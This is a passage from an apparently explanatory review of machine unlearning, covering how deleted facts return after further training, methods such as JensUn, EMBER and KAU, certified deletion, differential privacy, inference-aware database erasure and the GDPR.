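To explain why the other set succeeded, the researchers considered the stock phrase in each answer ("The full name of the author is") separately from the name that follows. Gradient ascent had suppressed the stock phrase more than the name. New questions of the same form restored the phrase, and the name came back with it. When the researchers paraphrased the forget set into many different forms before unlearning, the names no longer returned after 50 steps of unlearning. The model also lost less of its other knowledge.

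They also reconsidered the BLUR benchmark's earlier finding that training on text about the forgotten topic restores the most performance. BLUR had trained models for one pass over datasets of different sizes, so the larger datasets produced more updates. With equal numbers of steps, most of the advantage disappeared, and on the Harry Potter questions even meaningless Latin filler restored about as much performance as text about Harry Potter. The filler can't have taught the model anything about the books, so it presumably repaired the model's general ability to write an answer.

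### A trace without a right answer

A fact can also leave a trace in a model that never answers correctly. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a Qwen3 model twenty invented facts one after another, for example that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled. They didn't try to unlearn anything, but when they taught each fact by repeating a single statement, the later facts displaced the earlier ones. By the end, the model answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts correctly.

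They then used the probability of each statement to measure how much of the original learning remained. Suppose a statement's log probability is −60 before training, −10 just after the model learns the fact, and −25.5 at the end. The statement has kept 34.5 of the 50 units it gained, or 69%. The median in the experiment was also 69%, across 54 cases in which the model failed every question about a fact. About two thirds of the wrong answers contained material from facts the model had learned later.

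O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge they didn't show that anyone could recover the displaced facts. Some of the increase might also come from the model learning the general style of such statements, which would make any similar sentence more probable. Still, a test that counts only right answers would have scored these facts as completely forgotten.

### Deletions that mostly held

Some recent methods resist further training much better. JensUn, the method in *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025), trains a model to answer "No idea" to questions about the forget set and to keep its original answers elsewhere. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and has a fixed maximum.

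The choice of loss matters most at the start of unlearning, when the model gives "No idea" almost no probability. If that probability is q, the total pull on the model's output scores is 2(1 − q) under the usual loss and

q(1 − q) log((1 + q)/q)

under theirs. At q = 0.01, these are 1.98 and 0.05. The usual loss therefore changes the model sharply at first, before the term that protects other knowledge has had any effect. JensUn begins gently, and the researchers could run it for a long time without ruining the model.

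The test of JensUn used little-known historical facts, such as ones about the Cod Wars and the Salem witch trials. A fact counted as forgotten only if the model failed every paraphrase of the question. Before unlearning, Llama-3.2-3B answered 76% of the questions in at least one wording. After 400 steps of unlearning, followed by further training on retained facts, the model unlearned with JensUn answered 3%, while one unlearned by gradient ascent plus a loss on retained facts answered 53%. With only 200 steps of unlearning, the JensUn model answered none of the questions at first, but 23% after the further training.

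In a harder test, they trained a JensUn model on the forgotten facts from two of the five topics and asked about the other three. It answered 5% of those questions correctly after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000. If each topic has 20 questions, as the one on Salem does, 15% is 9 questions out of 60. Splitting the facts by topic makes it unlikely that the training facts implied the tested ones. The 15% is far below the 88% recovery that Deeb and Roger found, although the two experiments used different facts and models.

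By the definitions used here, a model that outputs "No idea" has suppressed a fact. The low recovery suggests either that thorough suppression can be hard to undo or that it eventually damages whatever stored the fact, but the test can't distinguish between the two.

Chen and colleagues' method finds weights that carry a strong signal for forgotten facts and almost none for retained ones, and sets them to zero. A training step changes a weight in proportion to the signal that passes through it, so training on retained facts will barely change these weights and the edit should last. On Llama-3.2-3B, one version had a leakage of 0.03 after training on retained facts and 0.08 on the mixture, less than half that of negative preference optimisation. But its general performance was 0.56, against 0.66 for the reference.

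They also used the principle to predict recovery without further training, by scoring how much an edit concentrates on weights that matter to the forgotten facts and spares the others. The rank correlation between this score and later recovery was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for the total size of the edit. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) reports a weaker predictor, which measures how accessible the forgotten knowledge still is inside the model. Its correlation with later recovery was 0.35, and it could not be used to certify that any individual fact was gone.

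Another approach edits the embeddings. Most unlearning methods change later layers and leave the vectors for words and word fragments unchanged, even though these vectors also carry knowledge. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, approximate each vector as a sum of directions it shares with a few other words. "Hogwarts" and "wand", for example, probably share a direction. Their method, EMBER, looks for directions that occur mainly in words from text about the unwanted concept, has a language model check them, and subtracts them from those words' vectors. After EMBER removed Harry Potter from one model, the model could still answer a question about Prince Harry.

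The test of EMBER covered 18 concepts, using multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%. Llama-3.1-8B scored 84% before any deletion. After unlearning with each of two earlier methods, followed by further training on paragraphs about the concept, it scored 70% and 76%. Adding EMBER lowered these scores to 47% and 52%. With the best combination, which included a related edit to the later layers, the model scored 35%, only six points more than before the further training. Random changes of similar size to the same vectors had much less effect, so the direction of the edit matters.

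This is good evidence that embeddings can help a deleted concept return, but weaker evidence about a single fact. Removing all of Harry Potter also removes most of the supporting facts, whereas deleting only Ana's nationality should leave her name's other associations intact. Suslik and colleagues themselves suspect the method may not work for very narrow or rare concepts.

Studies of hazardous knowledge report similarly mixed results, and *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) concludes that its method delays recovery but does not prevent it.

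### Why neighbours restore a deleted triple

In a knowledge graph model, all the facts about Ana share one vector, so an editor can't find weights that only the deleted facts use. Fazel and colleagues found that two recent unlearning methods fail for this reason.

Liu and colleagues' GraphDPO, which ranked deleted facts lower than full retraining did, trains the model to prefer substitute triples to the deleted ones and rehearses nearby retained facts. Xiao and colleagues' ZeroFisher estimates how the deleted facts influenced the vectors of nearby entities and shifts those vectors to cancel the influence. Both methods use the graph to decide which vectors to change or which facts to protect, but neither calculates how later training on the neighbouring facts will affect the deleted ones.

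Suppose, for example, that Ana's vector has two coordinates, x and y. The model's error on her employer, a retained fact, is the size of x, and its error on her nationality, the target, is the size of x + y. The original training puts Ana at (0, 0), where both errors are zero. Training a reference model without the nationality leaves y undetermined. Suppose it puts Ana at (0, −1), where the error is 0 on her employer and 1 on her nationality.

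An editor who wants the same error on the nationality, and takes the steepest route there, moves both coordinates equally:

| Model | Ana's position | Employer error | Nationality error | Nationality error after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reference | (0, −1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Edited | (−0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Before further training, the edited model matches the reference on the target. But the edit has spoiled the employer fact. When someone trains the model on Ana's employer again, x returns to 0 and y stays where it is. Half of the deletion disappears, although the new training never mentioned a nationality. The reference doesn't change, because its employer fact already fits. (If other retained facts had fixed y at 0, the reference would also have put Ana at (0, 0), and it would give her nationality by re-inference.)

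Fazel and colleagues traced the return of forgotten facts in real graph models to the entity vectors in this way. The relation vectors, such as the one for "nationality", contributed little. The same explanation roughly fits the language models that lost a stock phrase along with a name. In both cases, the edit damaged something useful, and repairing the damage partly reversed the deletion.

Their further training used only true facts, some from the retained set and some that no model had seen before. They tried 48 versions of this training. For each method, they report the peak leakage from the version that produced the most, in units of mean reciprocal rank.

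| Graph and model | GraphDPO | ZeroFisher | KAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237, TransE | 0.044 | 0.074 | 0.022 |
| FB15k-237, TransH | 0.039 | 0.069 | 0.021 |
| FB15k-237, RotatE | 0.064 | 0.086 | 0.024 |
| CoDEx-L, TransE | 0.052 | 0.108 | 0.021 |
| CoDEx-L, TransH | 0.062 | 0.144 | 0.031 |
| CoDEx-L, RotatE | 0.100 | 0.133 | 0.018 |

KAU is the paper's own method. We can judge the size of these numbers by comparing them with the gap between the original model and the reference on the deleted facts, which is all that a perfect deletion would remove. For TransE on FB15k-237, GraphDPO's leakage is 76% of that gap and ZeroFisher's is 129%. A figure above 100% means that the edit had pushed the facts below the reference's level, or that further training took them above the original model's score. In the first case, some of the leakage may come from the model regaining its ability to infer the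 facts, rather than from traces that the deletion left behind. GraphDPO's result is easier to interpret because its model ranked the facts nearly as low as the reference did before further training.

### Choosing an edit that later training won't undo

In the example, an editor could have avoided the problem by moving only y. The employer fact would still fit at (0, −1), so later training on it would have nothing to correct. Kernel-anticipated unlearning (KAU) searches for such edits among thousands of entities.

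The developer doesn't know which facts will arrive later, so at each step the method draws a random set of likely ones. Some are retained facts about the entities in the deleted triples. Others are stand-ins for facts that nobody has added yet, which combine one of those entities with a relation it already has and a partner that the original model finds plausible. The method then predicts how training on the set would move the entity vectors:

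Δ = −(ΦᵀΦ + Σ)⁻¹ Φᵀr

Here r lists how much worse each drawn fact fits than it did before the edit. The matrix Φ contains the rate at which each fact's distance changes as the vectors move, and Σ is a diagonal matrix with larger entries for shorter training. The "kernel" in the name is the matrix of products between the rows of Φ, which describes how training on one fact changes the score of another. The product is zero for facts with no entity in common, which makes the calculation manageable.

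For Ana, r is 0.5 and Φ has a single row, (−1, 0), since the employer's error falls as x rises towards 0. If Σ has 0.1 in each diagonal position, the formula moves x from −0.5 to about −0.05 and leaves y alone. In a simplified version of the theory, the fraction of an edit that survives in a given direction is

σ / (λ + σ)

where λ measures how strongly that direction affects the drawn facts and σ is the entry in Σ. Along x, λ is 1 and only 9% of the edit survives. Along y, λ is 0 and all of it does.

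The method scores each deleted fact twice, at the vectors' current positions and at the positions predicted after a later update. It counts the fact as forgotten only if both distances are large enough. If it checked only the predicted positions, it could choose an edit that hides the fact after that update but leaves the released model still ranking it highly. A separate term keeps retained facts close to their original distances, so later training has less to repair.

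In the tests, KAU leaked at most about half as much as GraphDPO and ranked retained facts better. When Fazel and colleagues compared methods at a similar depth of forgetting, leaving out the prediction raised leakage from 0.011 to 0.025. Replacing the prediction with the best existing defence they tried resulted in leakage of 0.015. Adding such defences to GraphDPO reduced its leakage by at most 11%.

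These results depend on how well the method's random draws resemble the real update. KAU was given the researchers' procedure for constructing updates, though not the facts they would contain, and a company's graph might grow in some other way. KAU's leakage for TransE on FB15k-237 is also 37.5% of the gap between the original and the reference. Even with no leakage, TransE would still have the mean reciprocal rank of about 0.22 that the reference achieves on deleted facts by itself.

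On CoDEx-L, KAU took 13 seconds, GraphDPO 73 seconds and full retraining four minutes. At that size a company might as well retrain, since the retrained model never saw the deleted facts and so has no trace of that training to leak. Anticipating the update becomes useful for much larger graphs, or when deletion requests arrive constantly.

### Starting again with a fresh model

Distillation can also remove residue. A developer first suppresses the fact in one model, then trains a new, randomly initialised model to copy the first one's outputs. The new model can't pick up traces that remain in the old weights but don't affect those outputs, which is why the randomly initialised copy in Lee and colleagues' experiment had no head start in learning Korean.

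The new model can still learn any information left in the old model's outputs. If the old model's answer is "I don't know" but it gives "Portugal" slightly more probability than it should, a new model trained to copy the full list of probabilities learns that preference too. The displaced facts in O'Neill and colleagues' experiment had left this kind of trace. Training the new model only on the old model's final answers would transfer less of this trace, but also less of everything else.

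Distillation doesn't prevent re-inference either. If the old model still answers that Ana was born in Porto and that Porto is in Portugal, the student learns both facts and may arrange its embeddings to fit them. Those embeddings could resemble the store rebuilt without Ana and Ben's friendship, which still gave the pair a score of 0.72.

A distilled model could therefore recover the fact and still have zero leakage, because the reference would recover it just as quickly. To prevent the recovery, the developer would have to remove supporting facts from the old model's outputs before distilling. The developer also has to train a new model, an expense that unlearning was meant to avoid.

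## What an erasure guarantee can promise

Further training, like every other test so far, can show that a deletion failed. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that the deletion worked, because a different update or a cleverer question might still recover the fact. Some researchers therefore look for a mathematical guarantee that covers every possible test. Such guarantees exist, mostly for simple models, but they compare the edited model with the retrained reference, so they don't rule out recovering a fact that the reference can infer.

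### Exact and certified unlearning

Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights, so training twice on the same data gives two different models. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, therefore call a deletion exact if every possible model is just as likely to result from it as from retraining without the deleted example.

Retraining without the deleted data meets this definition, but it can take a lot of computation. Ginart and colleagues studied k-means clustering, which sorts data points into groups and represents each group by its average. One of their two methods rounds each average to a point on a grid. Removing one point from a large group rarely changes the rounded average. If the rounded average stays the same, the model can stay as it is. Otherwise, the method retrains. Averaged across six datasets, the two methods handled deletions over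 100 times faster than the standard algorithm.

Deleting from an ordinary average is easier still. If a model stores the average m of k numbers, it can delete the number p exactly by replacing m with

(km − p) / (k − 1)

*Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) gives this as an example of perfect deletion. In the earlier graph example, where each entity's vector is an average, the formula also deletes Ana's nationality exactly. But her birthplace keeps her vector in the same place, so the model still predicts Portugal.

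For models that don't allow exact deletion, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, accept a close match. Let N be the model after the deletion and R a model retrained without the example. The removal is certified if, for every set T of possible models,

P(N in T) ≤ e^ε · P(R in T) + δ

P(R in T) ≤ e^ε · P(N in T) + δ

If ε and δ are both zero, the deletion is exact. With ε = 0.1, either procedure can make an outcome at most about 11% more likely than the other does, apart from the small allowance δ. Even someone who can read all the weights can then hardly tell whether the model ever saw the example.

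Weights very close to the reference can still reveal that a deleted example was in the training data. Guo and colleagues describe a linear model with a separate weight for each training example, which is zero unless that example was in the data. If an edit shrinks one of these weights to 0.001, the nonzero value still shows that the example was there. Their method therefore adds a random term to the loss during training. When a deletion request arrives, a single corrective step removes most of the example's influence, and the randomness hides the rest. By their theorem, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01 require noise with a standard deviation about 32 times the largest trace the step could leave. These traces can add up over repeated deletions, so a fixed amount of noise protects less with each request.

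Sekhari and colleagues use a slightly different comparison. They run the retrained model through the deletion procedure too, with an empty list of deletions. The procedure can then add the noise, so the original model doesn't need any.

### A certificate for a predictable fact

Suppose T is the set of models that answer "Portugal" when asked for Ana's nationality, and the retrained reference gives that answer with probability p. Rearranging the second inequality gives

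P(N in T) ≥ e^(−ε) · (p − δ)

With p = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is about 0.81, so the certificate requires the edited model to keep giving the deleted fact at least 81% of the time. Applying the first inequality to the models that don't answer "Portugal" gives a higher minimum. Their probability is at most 1.105 × 0.1 + 0.01, or about 12%, so the edited model must give the answer at least about 88% of the time.

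The table applies both inequalities, with the same ε and δ, to three invented cases:

| Deleted fact | Reference gives it | Certified model gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone number | 0.1% | 0% to 1.1% |
| Nationality, birthplace also deleted | 30% | 26% to 34% |
| Nationality, birthplace retained | 90% | 88% to 92% |

The certificate is fully adequate for the telephone number. It rules out suppressing the nationality, so a developer who wants a lower probability for it has to add the birthplace to the forget set, which changes the reference. A certificate can therefore be combined with a deep deletion, but the developer has to choose the supporting facts first.

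Removing the comparison with a retrained model from the definition of unlearning doesn't necessarily help. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) removes it because auditors usually have no retrained model to check against. Its definition instead limits what an observer can infer from the outputs about information that only the forget set contributed. Ana's nationality adds little to what the birthplace already suggests, so a model that meets this definition could still reveal it.

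Certificates are also hard to obtain for language models. Guo and colleagues' theorem covers linear models with well-behaved losses. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) says that nearly all provable approximations to retraining were developed for systems other than generative AI and don't transfer easily. Without a proof, a developer has to rely on tests, which may measure the wrong thing. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that several methods brought accuracy on forgotten data close to zero but left the models' internal representations much further from the reference than separately retrained models were from each other.

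A deletion method may also lack the information it needs. Suppose a model records only the most common nationality among people born in Porto. It could have learned "Portuguese" from five Portuguese people, or from three Portuguese people and two Italians. If two of the Portuguese people ask for deletion, retraining would give "Portuguese" in the first case and "Italian" in the second. A method that receives only the model and the two deleted records can't determine which is right. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, prove limits of this kind for several standard learning algorithms. They conclude that a model designed for such deletions may have to retain more information about its training data than an ordinarily trained model does.

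### When a missing answer reveals the deletion

If a developer ignores the certificate and pushes the fact well below the reference's level, the gap can make observers suspect a deletion, as it could in the graph models. Suppose a user knows that Ana's nationality isn't in the current training data. Perhaps nobody ever recorded it, or perhaps the company deleted it, and the user puts the probability of deletion at 1%. The user asks the model, and it doesn't answer "Portugal". A model that had never seen the fact would fail to give this answer 10% of the time, while one that suppresses it would fail 99% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a deletion rises from 1% to about 9%.

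If the model gives a stock refusal that a model without the deletion would produce 0.1% of the time, the probability that there was a deletion rises to about 91%. Under the certificate above, failing to answer "Portugal" could raise it to at most 1.2%. A user who has detected the deletion and knows Ana's birthplace can also guess what the company deleted. If the deleted fact is a criminal conviction, most of the harm may come from users learning that there was something to delete.

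Unlearning can draw attention to the data it removes, which researchers call the Streisand effect. *Boundary Unlearning* (2023) measured this in image classifiers with an attack that tries to recognise training images. After one earlier unlearning method was applied, the attack's success rate on the deleted images was 0%, far below its rate on a retrained model. The paper treats this result as a privacy failure, although the method would get a perfect score on a benchmark that rewarded low attack rates.

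*ForgetMark* (2026) uses this effect by making a language model forget 100 chosen answers, so that the owner can later recognise copies of the model by the low probability they assign to those answers. With thresholds calibrated on other models, false alarms were close to zero. This is good evidence that heavy suppression leaves a mark that can be recognised, at least by someone who knows which questions to ask.

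Matching the reference protects against this test but not against comparing the model before and after the deletion. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) notes that attackers who can query both versions can sometimes reconstruct deleted text from the differences in probability. An auditor who wants proof of deletion looks for the same differences. The company could let the auditor compare the two versions in private, but many users will have saved answers from the old one.

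### Why outside knowledge defeats an absolute promise

A simpler guarantee would be that nobody can use the model to learn the deleted fact. In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a similar aim for databases, that access to a database should not let anyone learn something about an individual that they couldn't learn without it. Dwork and Naor proved in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (2010) that no useful database can meet this standard against every possible outsider.

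They explain the idea with a story about height. Suppose the exact height of Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is a secret, and a database publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities. Someone has heard that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This reveals little by itself, but with the database that person can work out Gross's height.

The proof constructs such a hint for any useful database. Suppose the secret is a single digit, 7, and the database reveals a statistic that ends in 4, which the outsider couldn't have guessed. The hint is that the secret is 3 more than the last digit of that statistic. Every digit remains equally likely until the outsider sees the database and can work out the 7. Only a database that reveals nothing new is safe from every such hint. The same reasoning applies to a language model. Someone might know only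 that Ana comes from the country where the river Douro meets the sea, and the model can tell them that this is Portugal. Dwork and Naor admit that the outsider in their proof is arguably contrived, and they don't want anyone to give up on limiting disclosure. But anyone who makes a guarantee has to take some account of what outsiders know.

In the story, the leak occurs even if Gross isn't in the database, so deleting Gross's record can't prevent it. Dwork and Naor therefore recommend a relative guarantee, differential privacy. For any two datasets that differ by one person's record, each possible set of outputs must have nearly the same probability, within a factor of e^ε. Someone may still work out Gross's height, but Gross's decision to contribute data makes almost no difference to whether they can.

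A model trained this way needs no editing when someone asks for deletion. Guo and colleagues point out that it already meets their definition of certified removal, because it hardly depends on any one record. For the same reason, it can't store facts about individuals. If a model trained without Ana's record outputs her correct birthplace 1% of the time, then with ε = 0.1 a model trained with the record can do so at most 1.1% of the time. Differential privacy suits a model meant to learn general patterns, such as which symptoms go with which disease, but not one meant to store particular people's birthplaces.

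The protection also weakens when several records contain the same information. With ε = 0.1, the permitted factor is about 1.1 for one record but about 148 (e^5) for fifty. If each document counts as a record, a fact repeated on fifty web pages gets little protection.

Unlearning can be less restrictive than differential privacy because it only has to act on the records that people ask to delete. For a class of simple models with n training examples and d parameters, Sekhari and colleagues compared how many examples each approach can delete before predictions on new data get worse. Differential privacy allows roughly n/√d deletions, and their unlearning method allows roughly n/d^(1/4). With a million examples and 10,000 parameters, that is about 10,000 deletions for differential privacy and 100,000 for their method, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

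### Erasing data relative to stated rules

A developer can still make a weaker promise, that an observer won't learn much about the deleted fact using only the rules of inference and outside knowledge the developer has named. Database researchers have developed this idea further than language model researchers.

*Meaningful Data Erasure in the Presence of Dependencies* (Chakraborty, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a table of names, cities and area codes. One rule is that anyone in Irvine, California, has the area code 714 or 949. Suppose a company records Alice's area code first and her city, Irvine, later. If it then deletes only the area code, the city narrows the code to two possibilities. That inference wasn't possible when Alice supplied the area code, so the company must delete the city too. If the company had recorded the city first, it could keep the city, because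 the inference would already have been possible.

The principle is that after a deletion, no one should be able to use the rules to infer anything about the value that they couldn't already infer when the company first stored it. Finding the smallest set of extra deletions is NP-hard, as it is for deep unlearning, but in tests on five datasets the average number of extra deletions was low.

This standard lies between the two that researchers apply to models. Comparing the model with one retrained without the deleted data would allow the city to remain in both cases, while banning all inference would require removing it in both. The compromise makes sense if Alice accepted whatever the company could already work out when she supplied the data. But it treats two people with identical records differently if the company recorded their entries in a different order. It would also be hard to apply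 to a language model, because the training text often doesn't show which fact came first.

A later paper, *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases* (Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2026), explains how the extra deletions can reveal information. In its example, an employee's pay band can be inferred from their level, or from their team and job title together, and their manager's identity indicates their level. To block every route, a company would have to delete the level, the manager, and either the team or the title. If team and title predict pay only in band 3 and above, and the company deletes them to protect someone's pay, an observer who notices the gap can infer that this person is probably in one of those bands.

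The paper therefore proposes limiting how far an observer's beliefs can shift after seeing both the remaining data and the pattern of deletions. It separates possible leakage through the stated rules, which the system can control, from leakage through rules nobody has listed, which the company can try to bound or report as a remaining risk. The guarantee may not last, because new data can strengthen a rule that was weak when the data was deleted. A language model would therefore need to be checked again after every round of further training.

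For Ana, the company might assume that an observer knows basic geography, knows that 30% of the people in the data are Portuguese, and can ask the model unlimited questions. It would then promise that the observer will end up giving "Portuguese" a probability of at most 35%. If the model reveals her birthplace, the company has broken this promise. An observer who already knows her birthplace starts at 90%, so the company can promise only that the model won't raise that person's estimate much.

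A vector database, which lets a program search documents by their embeddings, can also hold residue. It links each new record to its neighbours, and deleting the record leaves behind other links that it had shaped. *Ghost Echoes* (2026) counts the erasure as complete only if searches give the same results as if the record had never been there. One remedy is a history-independent data structure, whose stored form depends only on its current contents. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) combines such structures with Ginart and colleagues' definition, so that deletion covers both the stored records and the model trained on them.

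### Three positions on what to aim for

Matching the retrained reference gives researchers a precise target that doesn't depend on anyone's list of rules. It leaves other people's data in place and doesn't draw attention to the deletion. It also fits one common reason for deletion requests, that the person never agreed to the use of their data. Bogen and colleagues note that when consent is the issue, later inferences may be acceptable as long as they come from data the company is allowed to use.

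The target is less precise than it looks, because someone has to decide which training examples contain the fact. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a model that should forget copyrighted images of Spiderman may keep photographs of people in Spiderman costumes. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because its training data included people's holiday photographs from places like Disney World.

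Proponents of non-inferability, such as Wu and colleagues, reply that someone who wants a fact deleted usually cares whether other people can find it out, and gains little if the model can still infer it another way. This is the strongest reason for going beyond the reference. But requiring non-inferability can deprive other people of accurate information, and it depends on rules that are never complete.

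A third group doubts that removing knowledge from a model can control what people do with it. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, imagine a model that knows what cats and zebras are, and what "big" and "striped" mean. Its developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger. A user then writes in the prompt that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. Removing "striped" would prevent this, but it would damage what the model knows about zebras. Since even exact unlearning fails here, they argue that developers will need to filter prompts and answers.

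Their argument concerns dangerous or forbidden knowledge, and they explicitly leave privacy aside. It does not apply to Ana's telephone number, because a user would have to know the number already to put it in the prompt. It applies better to her nationality, because a user can supply her birthplace and the model can infer nationality from it. Bogen and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a retrained model infers someone's state of health from details in the prompt and what it learned about similar people.

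To block a fact, a filter has to recognise it, so the company may have to keep the information that someone asked it to delete. A filter on Ana's nationality won't stop a user from asking where Ana was born. Users who can download the model can run it without the filter. Shumailov and colleagues accept that filtering has limits and that a malicious user can learn from a refusal what to look for. Bogen and colleagues do not regard filtering as a substitute for removal either. They expect both to fall short, and they want courts and policymakers to judge whether a company made a reasonable effort.

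These positions address different harms, so they conflict less than they seem to. Matching the reference addresses a complaint about how a company used someone's data. If the complaint is about what strangers can learn, the company needs to limit inference, and a filter may be the cheapest way to do part of that.

### What European law asks for

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation sets out when people can demand erasure, for example after withdrawing the consent on which a company relied. There are exceptions, including some for legal obligations and the public interest. The article doesn't mention trained models. Bogen and colleagues report that machine learning researchers often assume it covers trained models, but that the question remains open.

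Under Opinion 28/2024 from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set or obtain it by querying the model. Regulators should consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. This standard is closer to a limit on what a plausible outsider could infer than to exact unlearning or the absolute promise that Dwork and Naor ruled out. But it determines whether data protection law applies to the model at all, and doesn't define a successful erasure.

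Bogen and colleagues see an older line of cases, on search results, as the closest legal parallel to output suppression. In a 2019 ruling on requests to remove links from Google's search results, the EU's Court of Justice required Google to stop showing the links to users in the EU, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. Bogen and colleagues expect regulators to judge a model's filters by how hard it is to extract the hidden information.

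Inferred facts can be personal data. The regulation defines personal data as "any information relating to" an identifiable person, regardless of how a company obtained it. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that data which indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation qualify for the special protection given to sensitive data. If a company uses a model to infer Ana's nationality and saves the result, she should therefore be able to ask the company to erase it, subject to the usual conditions. The law is less clear when the model could make the inference but nobody has asked it to. Bogen and colleagues suggest that suppressing the output may be the more suitable remedy in that case.

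Ana can also ask the company to erase the birthplace, which is personal data too. This would remove a supporting fact, and she wouldn't need a legal theory of inference to request it. But she has no obvious right to make the model forget that Porto is in Portugal or that her son Rui is Portuguese.
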